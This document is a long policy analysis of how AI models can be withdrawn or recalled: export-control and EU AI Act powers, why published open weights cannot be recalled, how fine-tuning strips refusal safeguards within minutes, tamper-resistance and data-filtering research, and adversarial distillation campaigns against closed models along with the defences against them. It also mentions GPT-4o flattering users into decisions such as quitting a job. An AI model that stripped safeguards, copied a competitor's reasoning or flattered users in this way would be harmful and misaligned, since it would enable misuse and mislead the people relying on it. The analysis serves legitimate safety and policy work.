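When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, it did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but using one to cut off every foreign national from a model already on general sale was unprecedented.

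Members of Congress from both parties soon asked for an explanation. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the department on 18 June asking it to confirm which regulation it had used, and Duncan (2026) reported that day that the government had given no official explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also called the order a step towards objective standards for the whole government. In an August letter, senators were still asking which standards and legal powers the administration relied on (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). A developer would struggle to predict from this what finding might trigger another order.

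The European Union has a more formal procedure. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request lesser measures to reduce a serious risk, and it may first open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments. The Act set these powers to begin on 2 August 2026.

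The EU AI Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back from customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a closed model, both would amount to blocking access from the EU. This is simpler than checking users' nationality, because a company can usually tell roughly where a request comes from. But people outside the EU could keep using the model, and some people inside would disguise their location.

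US authorities have also made companies delete models for good. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had used their pictures to develop the technology. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built from those pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the models it had built from the data, which may be worth more than the data itself.

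Everalbum and WW had built models for narrow purposes. A general-purpose model learns from the work of millions of people, and no developer can yet reliably remove one source's influence from the weights. An order to delete such a model would also destroy what it had learned lawfully, and the developer would have to repeat months of training. In its December 2023 copyright suit, The New York Times nevertheless sought the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models that contain its work.

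### What withdrawal doesn't reach

Rolling back a model doesn't change the answers it has already given. If GPT-4o encouraged somebody to quit a job on 26 April 2025, the rollback three days later didn't restore the job. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the episode describes any attempt to warn people who had asked for advice that week. A notice in the affected conversations would have taken little effort, and some of those people might have reconsidered before acting.

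Withdrawing a model also does not undo what people or software have already done with its help. The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, required it to delete its face-recognition models. The FTC alleged that false matches had led staff to accuse innocent shoppers of theft, and deleting the software did nothing for those shoppers. Likewise, if anyone used Fable 5 to find a vulnerability in the model's first three days, they still knew about it after the model was switched off. Only the vulnerable software's maintainers could fix it.

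A developer with good records can at least work out whom to warn. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it accepts that this policy puts some customers off. The records help only if somebody discovers the misuse within that time.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't recover data that has left the developer's servers. A competitor that saved the model's answers while the model was online can still train its own model on them, and an order to delete a face-recognition model won't retrieve photographs that the company has already given to others.

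## Recalling published model weights

OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back in about a day, but it cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two cases and reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone.

Fewer people hold a copy than the number of downloads, because one company's servers may download the same files many times. But a complete recall would have to reach every holder, because the files can spread again from a single missed copy.

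### Why a recall fails

Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that its open-weight model is unusually good at writing malware. It can delete the files from its Hugging Face page, which stops new downloads there, but the copies people have already downloaded remain. The developer mostly doesn't know who has those copies, since many models can be downloaded without an account.

Some people who downloaded the weights will have put up mirrors, which are copies on other sites or under other accounts. The developer can ask each site to take its copy down, and large sites usually cooperate. Torrents are harder to stop because users pass pieces of the files directly to one another, with no central server to switch off.

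Many of the copies will also no longer match the original. Users often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of the original 16. This cuts a 140-gigabyte model to about 35 gigabytes, and the compressed model usually works nearly as well. A platform that searches for exact copies of the original file will miss these compressed versions.

Other users train the model further on their own data or merge it with another model, then publish the result under a new name. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to find and remove models that break platform rules. Models derived from a recalled one would be hard to find among so many others.

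A downloaded model can run without an internet connection. The developer then can't send it a command to stop, and people elsewhere usually won't know that it is running. The European Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but the provider can't reach these copies.

Corrected weights may not reach everyone who would want them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a large share of other companies' products are built on a few open models, so one flaw can turn up in all of them. The developer can publish corrected weights within days, but each of those companies has to notice, test and install them. Some will have gone out of business or forgotten which model they used.

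### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta lost control of its large language model LLaMA within about a week of announcing it on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but in early March somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but the torrent kept circulating. By mid-March, programmers had compressed the smallest version enough to run it on a laptop. Meta's licence still banned commercial use, which probably kept established companies away from the leaked files but didn't stop hobbyists. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for general download.

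In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down about a day later. The team said it had forgotten to test the models for toxicity (abusive or hateful output), as Microsoft's release process required. Users had already saved the files and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, and commercial hosts later offered the largest published version to paying customers. Microsoft had released it under a permissive licence that allowed this.

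Nobody has shown that WizardLM-2 did any particular harm, and a skipped test doesn't make a model dangerous. The case matters because Microsoft acted faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, yet the weights could not be recalled after just one day of availability.

A thief who copies a closed model's weights from its developer's servers can run them, retrain them and pass them on as if the developer had published them. The developer has a stronger legal claim against the thief and any site that hosts the files than it would if it had published them. It can sue or ask the police to investigate, but neither step deletes a hidden copy. If the thief keeps the files private, fewer people can misuse the model, but the developer may not find out that anyone has it.

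### What a developer or host can still do

| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delist the files | Slows the spread, most of all in the first hours | Earlier downloads and mirrors |
| Warn users | Reaches people who want a safe model and follow the news | People who want the fault, who now know that it exists |
| Change the licence | Sets terms for future versions and deters companies that obey licences | The old version, usually on its old terms |
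| Publish a safer successor | Draws ordinary users away over months | Anyone with a reason to stay behind |
| Trace variants | Helps platforms find renamed or altered copies | Private copies, and variants whose makers have hidden their origin |
| Add filters or refuse service at a hosting company | Limits misuse by that company's customers | People who run the model themselves |

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says developers cannot roll back published weights but recommends halting downloads anyway, because this slows the spread. Timing probably matters a lot. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of 3 million downloads a month, a one-day delay allows about 100,000 more.

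A warning can backfire if it describes the fault in enough detail for people to exploit it. Software companies face the same problem and usually publish the repair with the warning. That helps less with open weights, since attackers can keep the old version.

Licences mainly restrain companies with lawyers. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 grant irrevocable permission, so a developer who regrets using one can change the terms only for later versions. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited, and Tse and colleagues say that use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version. Some licences contain few terms aimed at misuse. According to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires some hosting businesses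 to sign a separate agreement and some products to display Moonshot's branding, but neither condition applies to internal use.

UK AISI also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This is probably the most useful step against accidental harm, because most people want a better model and will switch to it without being told why. It is much less useful against deliberate misuse.

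Tracing takes two main forms. A developer can build a watermark into the weights before release, such as a pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a secret phrase, and look for it later. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights statistically to work out whether one descends from the other, which doesn't require the developer to do anything before release. UK AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations because people can evade them with some effort, but they are still useful. It thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to adopt them. Both methods need access to the suspect model or its answers, so they can't find a copy that its owner never shares.

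All of these steps lower k, the share out of reach in the formula given earlier, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A reviewer who needs a figure should assume that k stays close to 1 for deliberate misuse and falls slowly for accidents.

### Why built-in refusals do not last

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, largely by rewarding refusals. By then the model has already learned about poisons or computer viruses from the training text used in the first stage. Refusal training mostly changes whether the model will share that information and leaves the information in the weights.

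Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further and remove its trained refusals. UK AISI says people can undo current safeguards of this kind in minutes, with a few dozen training examples. If the developer ships a separate filter with the model, a user can run the model without it. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts an open model for customer service may make it less safe without noticing.

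In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about lethal poisons, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave instructions for a chemical attack. Meta declined to comment. Google replied that such tampering is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before launch.

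Most users don't need to tamper with a model themselves, because other people publish altered versions. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) quotes the maker of one tampering tool, who said that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and many of the downloaders may just want a chatbot that swears or writes erotica. But harmful use is well documented in at least one area. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

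A wider test gave the same result. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit FAR.AI tried a range of tampering attacks on 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of all of them (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026).

Someone jailbreaking a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 has to get past its classifier on each request, while Anthropic keeps records and can block the account. With an open model, an attacker has to succeed only once, in private, and the altered copy then works for everyone who downloads it.

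### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. A keyword search first flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

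The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights), more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge.

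The defence failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a textbook passage or scientific paper containing the answer, because the model could still use it. This is a serious gap, since many models can now search the web. A model that lacks information about a subject may be worse at finding and judging sources, as a layperson is, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

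It is also unclear whether the result holds for much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. In contrast to O'Brien's result, Casper and colleagues report that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on how well a developer builds the filter, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to check. Independent replication would be useful, because several of the people making this assessment, including O'Brien and Casper, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and UK AISI was a partner in it.

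Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge. It has worked less well on very narrow scientific topics and on habits such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Hacking may be the hardest case, because removing the knowledge an attacker needs to recognise a vulnerability also makes the model useless to a programmer who wants to repair it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

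A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Commonly, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe after such retraining. In another version, called unlearning, the developer trains the model to behave as though it had forgotten a subject.

Inventors of such defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues say that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since 300 steps would use 9,600 examples if each step used 32.

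In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues showed that the results of retests depended heavily on the attack's settings, and a defence that looked strong under its inventor's settings could fail under slightly different ones. When a defence did hold, the model tended to lose general knowledge and fluency. Unlearning has also fared badly. Tse and colleagues describe work in which researchers restored supposedly forgotten knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge had only been hidden.

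Even a large improvement might not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be harder, but they don't know how much harder. A defence that deters casual attackers is still worth having, as long as nobody presents it as protection against a well-funded group.

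A few proposals would let the developer keep some control after release by holding back part of the model on its own servers, tying the model to approved hardware, or encrypting it so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. At present, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and special hardware would shut out many users. Encryption of this kind has so far been practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3 has. A model released in any of these ways is also not fully open, since users can't run it independently.

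Staged release is simpler and already in use. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A developer using this approach can reverse the release at any stage before it publishes the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove its safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace and colleagues retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they rewarded the model for solving problems related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into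 a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Some of the margins were small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. Other open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially, and it went ahead with the release.

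The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it seems, because o3 ran behind OpenAI's filters and monitoring and gpt-oss doesn't. A score that is acceptable for a closed model may be too high for one that anyone can alter. The comparison with other open models is more relevant because it helps show how much risk the release adds to what those models already pose.

OpenAI's test attack on its own model was probably stronger than most outsiders could have managed in August 2025, because its staff knew the model and had plenty of computing power. But the published weights will still be available when retraining methods and search tools have improved. OpenAI can repeat the test every year, but if the result changes, it can do little more than warn people.

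Still, this is a much better basis for a decision than testing the model with its refusals in place, which shows almost nothing about what an attacker could do with it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### How long a capability stays closed

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw its own model, but it can't stop others from publishing one that is equally capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier put the lag at three months. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag for any single ability can differ considerably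 from the average, and models tuned to well-known tests may look closer to the lead than they are.

For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network.

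The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models in the comparison and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder UK AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

These figures come from before any open model had matched Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that appeared in April 2026 and brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that the measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If the lag did hold, an open model would catch up with them between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 had not caught up as of July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for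 AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly below the newest closed models. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights.

The lag between closed and open models limits the benefit of withdrawing a closed model. If the US government had kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely, and open models had continued to trail by 4 to 7 months, attackers would have had a comparable tool by the winter that no developer could switch off. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for instance by letting software maintainers find and repair vulnerabilities with the closed model before attackers have a comparable tool.

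### The case for open weights

The benefits of publishing weights are as permanent as the risks. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will switch it off overnight, as happened to the British hospitals piloting Fable 5. The hospital can also keep patients' records in the building and adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. Users who grow attached to an open model can keep it without having to plead with the company that made it, as GPT-4o's users did with OpenAI.

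No single company or government can take an open model away from everyone. People who fear a concentration of power in a few AI companies see this as the main reason to publish model weights, and the events of June 2026 have strengthened their case. For the same reason, published weights cannot be recalled.

Outsiders can also study an open model far more closely than a closed one. Some research on how models work, including part of UK AISI's, requires access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers examine a model close to the most advanced of its time. Much of what is known about fragile safeguards comes from people attacking open models and publishing the results. Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory that tested 21 models, still calls open weights "essential to AI research and accountability" in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses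 found in leading open AI models*, and notes that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they relied on estimates for open science and open-source software in general. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but don't count this as evidence of safety because the models are becoming more capable. That is reasonable, but the harm is still a forecast, while many of the benefits already exist.

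Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI and so have a stake in the answer, argue that open weights can also make society more resilient by giving defenders tools they can inspect and adapt. They say the effect on overall risk depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. This probably varies by field. A software maintainer who finds a vulnerability with an open model can repair it the same week, but a better model does much less to speed up the production and distribution of a vaccine.

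Most of the benefits of open models don't depend on dangerous knowledge. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens can still translate, write code and run in a clinic, so carefully filtering out that knowledge would affect most users very little. Hacking skills can't be separated as cleanly from useful ones, so developers of the most capable open models will have to decide whether defenders gain more from them than attackers do, knowing they can't undo a release.

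## Stopping copies made by training on a model's outputs

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of its model's capabilities, because a competitor can train another model on the first one's answers. Developers call this distillation, and they call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and others offer tools that let business customers do the same. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI calls adversarial distillation.

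### How a student learns from a teacher

The copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to make those answers likely. In one line, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a student with weights θ would give that answer. Since a model writes one word or part of a word at a time, the training also works word by word. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.1, training nudges the weights to raise it, and does this again for every word of every answer. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula. The copier needs only text, which is what a paying customer receives.

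Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is more useful to a copier than the answer alone. The answer to a hard programming problem may be one corrected line, while the reasoning shows which files the model checked, which explanations it ruled out and why, so a model trained on it has many more steps to imitate. For this reason OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning. Researchers haven't settled how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning text. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points to conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, does more to improve reasoning.

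The student model mostly doesn't acquire the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers and account monitoring run outside the teacher, so the student can't learn them from the teacher's answers. Refusals appear in the training data only if the copier asks for something forbidden and keeps the teacher's refusal. If the copier asks for help with ordinary programming, the data will contain few refusals, and the student will learn a good deal of skill that is also useful for breaking into computers. The copier can add its own safeguards, but the method doesn't require it to.

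Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested something similar with censorship. Their teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on matched control questions. The students trained on its outputs got better at financial reasoning but showed no more censorship than the American model they started from. This suggests that a student can pick up a skill without the teacher's habits on other subjects. However, their company has an interest in the result because it has released a finance model built on this work, and declining to discuss Chinese politics isn't the same as declining to write malware.

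### The campaigns against American models

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that say competitors copied them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

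That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompts about the same few skills. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

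In July, OpenAI faced a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, but didn't say how many of these attempts succeeded. It then found related activity from over 15,000 users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that one actor was behind all the activity. OpenAI had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July, four weeks after it began.

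In September three US agencies, CISA (which handles civilian cybersecurity), the NSA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory alleges that the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because that figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The advisory carries more weight than a company's complaint about its competitors, but the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records.

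### China's denial, and how much distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. It also accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models" (ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*).

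American companies do distil Chinese models, as the study by Yu and colleagues shows. But the American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of use, and nobody needs a false identity to collect answers from DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek publishes their weights. Chinese officials have partly acknowledged this distinction. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as common practice but said they were willing to act on proven theft.

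It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The US agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also played a part. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert warns that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of impact. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers made the student model worse, so a company has to work out which data help and how to combine them.

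Nobody outside the Chinese companies can compare their models with versions trained without the outputs of American models. If American defences against distillation work over the next year and Chinese developers keep pace anyway, distillation probably mattered less than the US government thinks. This would be only a rough test, because the developers still have the outputs they collected earlier.

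### GLM-5.3

Anthropic says that Z.AI (Zhipu) distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model it released in stages. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic reports that Z.AI first tried Claude Fable 5, failed because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company.

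CAISI, a US government testing centre, later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. Anthropic's investigation found the model's safeguards easy to get around. Z.AI didn't immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment on the accusation.

The September advisory supports part of this. It says that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. Nobody has shown publicly how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from those tokens and how much from Z.AI's own work.

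If Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5's safeguards worked, but the skills were copied anyway. A copier can use any model that is better than its own at the skill it wants, so a developer that protects its newest model also has to protect the older ones it still sells, and it depends on competitors to do the same. Z.AI has published its model's weights, so it can no longer control whatever the model learned from American models either.

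### What the new defences have achieved

| Company and date | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Data that distillers harvested from Claude | Not given as a total | 90 to 99% lower |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Success of attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Success of attacks on reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

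All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls its result "early evidence". The result comes from live traffic, so it is more realistic than a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. If some copiers have learned to hide better, the measured amount of copying will fall by more than the actual amount.

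The measure also seems narrower than the headline suggests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, but distillers can still save the final answers. Anthropic says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, and it expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

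OpenAI's figures come from an internal test described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Six attacking models adapted their approach to the target's responses, using only information that an outside user would have. In 1,000 attempts of the first kind, they would have succeeded about 540 times against GPT-6 Astra as first released, and about twice against GPT-6.2 Astra with the newer safeguards. OpenAI changed the model as well as the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. People with months to work on the problem may also find methods that the six models didn't.

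These measures also burden honest customers. Anthropic says its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 10,000 blocked requests in every 10 million legitimate ones, and it charges for some blocked requests. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The outlet also reports that some software built on the new models will run more slowly, cost more or give worse answers unless its developers change how it handles long conversations.

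Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewording a model's reasoning so that it keeps its meaning but a student model trained on it learns poorly. The same method can hide a watermark in the text, which might later help show that a student was trained on it. Such defences may work less well than tests suggest. *The Distillation Game* found that students recovered much more of the teacher's ability on two sets of mathematics problems when their trainers adapted to the defence.

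The US agencies suggest that companies send suspected copiers to weaker models, or vary the answers they get, without telling them. This could waste a lot of a copier's money. It could also leave a wrongly suspected customer with worse answers and no explanation, so a company would need to be quite sure that a customer is copying before doing it.

### Does hiding the reasoning keep hacking skills from spreading?

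OpenAI tested this by training two students from the same starting model. The teacher, a model of Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users can normally see. The other got the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and compared them on two hacking tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in software such as web browsers.

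| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning allowed in the test | Score with summaries | Score with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Most | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Most | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Most | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Most | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | After | Little | 18.0% | 13.6% |

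"Most" was about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count, and "little" was about 16,000. Before the further training, the student with the full reasoning usually did better. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that afterwards it led only at the largest token allowance, and the other student did better at smaller ones. Perhaps a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

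OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results support this for an attacker who can afford long runs. But the student with summaries still went from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent on SEC-bench Pro without the hidden reasoning. Some of that gain came from the reinforcement learning, not the teacher. The experiment used one starting model and one training method, and OpenAI says it will try others.

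### The answers already collected

Suppose a copier collects 1 million exchanges a month for six months before the developer notices. By then it has 6 million. The table shows what it would have after another year.

| Defence from month seven | New exchanges each month | Stock a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 18 million |
| 90% cut | 100,000 | 7.2 million |
| 99% cut | 10,000 | 6.12 million |

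With the 99 per cent cut, the copier would need 50 years to collect another 6 million exchanges. But it still has the first 6 million and can keep training on them. Detecting the campaign a month earlier would have helped far more than raising the cut from 99 to 99.9 per cent. It would have stopped the copier from collecting 1 million exchanges, which would now take it more than eight years.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay once for an American model's solution to a hard problem and use it in several rounds of training, according to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*. Even a small supply of answers can be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. The 10,000 exchanges a month that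 remain after a 99 per cent cut would be enough for a project of that size.

Saved outputs lose value as newer models overtake the one that produced them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). That may be true of a company's ability to keep up with the newest models, but a distilled model that can already find software vulnerabilities keeps that ability after the original model's developer closes an account.

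### Conversations collected by intermediaries

A copier can also get answers from other people's conversations. Anyone who relays messages between users and a model, such as a reseller of access, can store the messages and then train on them or sell them. This is hard to detect because the requests come from people with real questions, so a developer looking for repetitive prompts may find nothing unusual.

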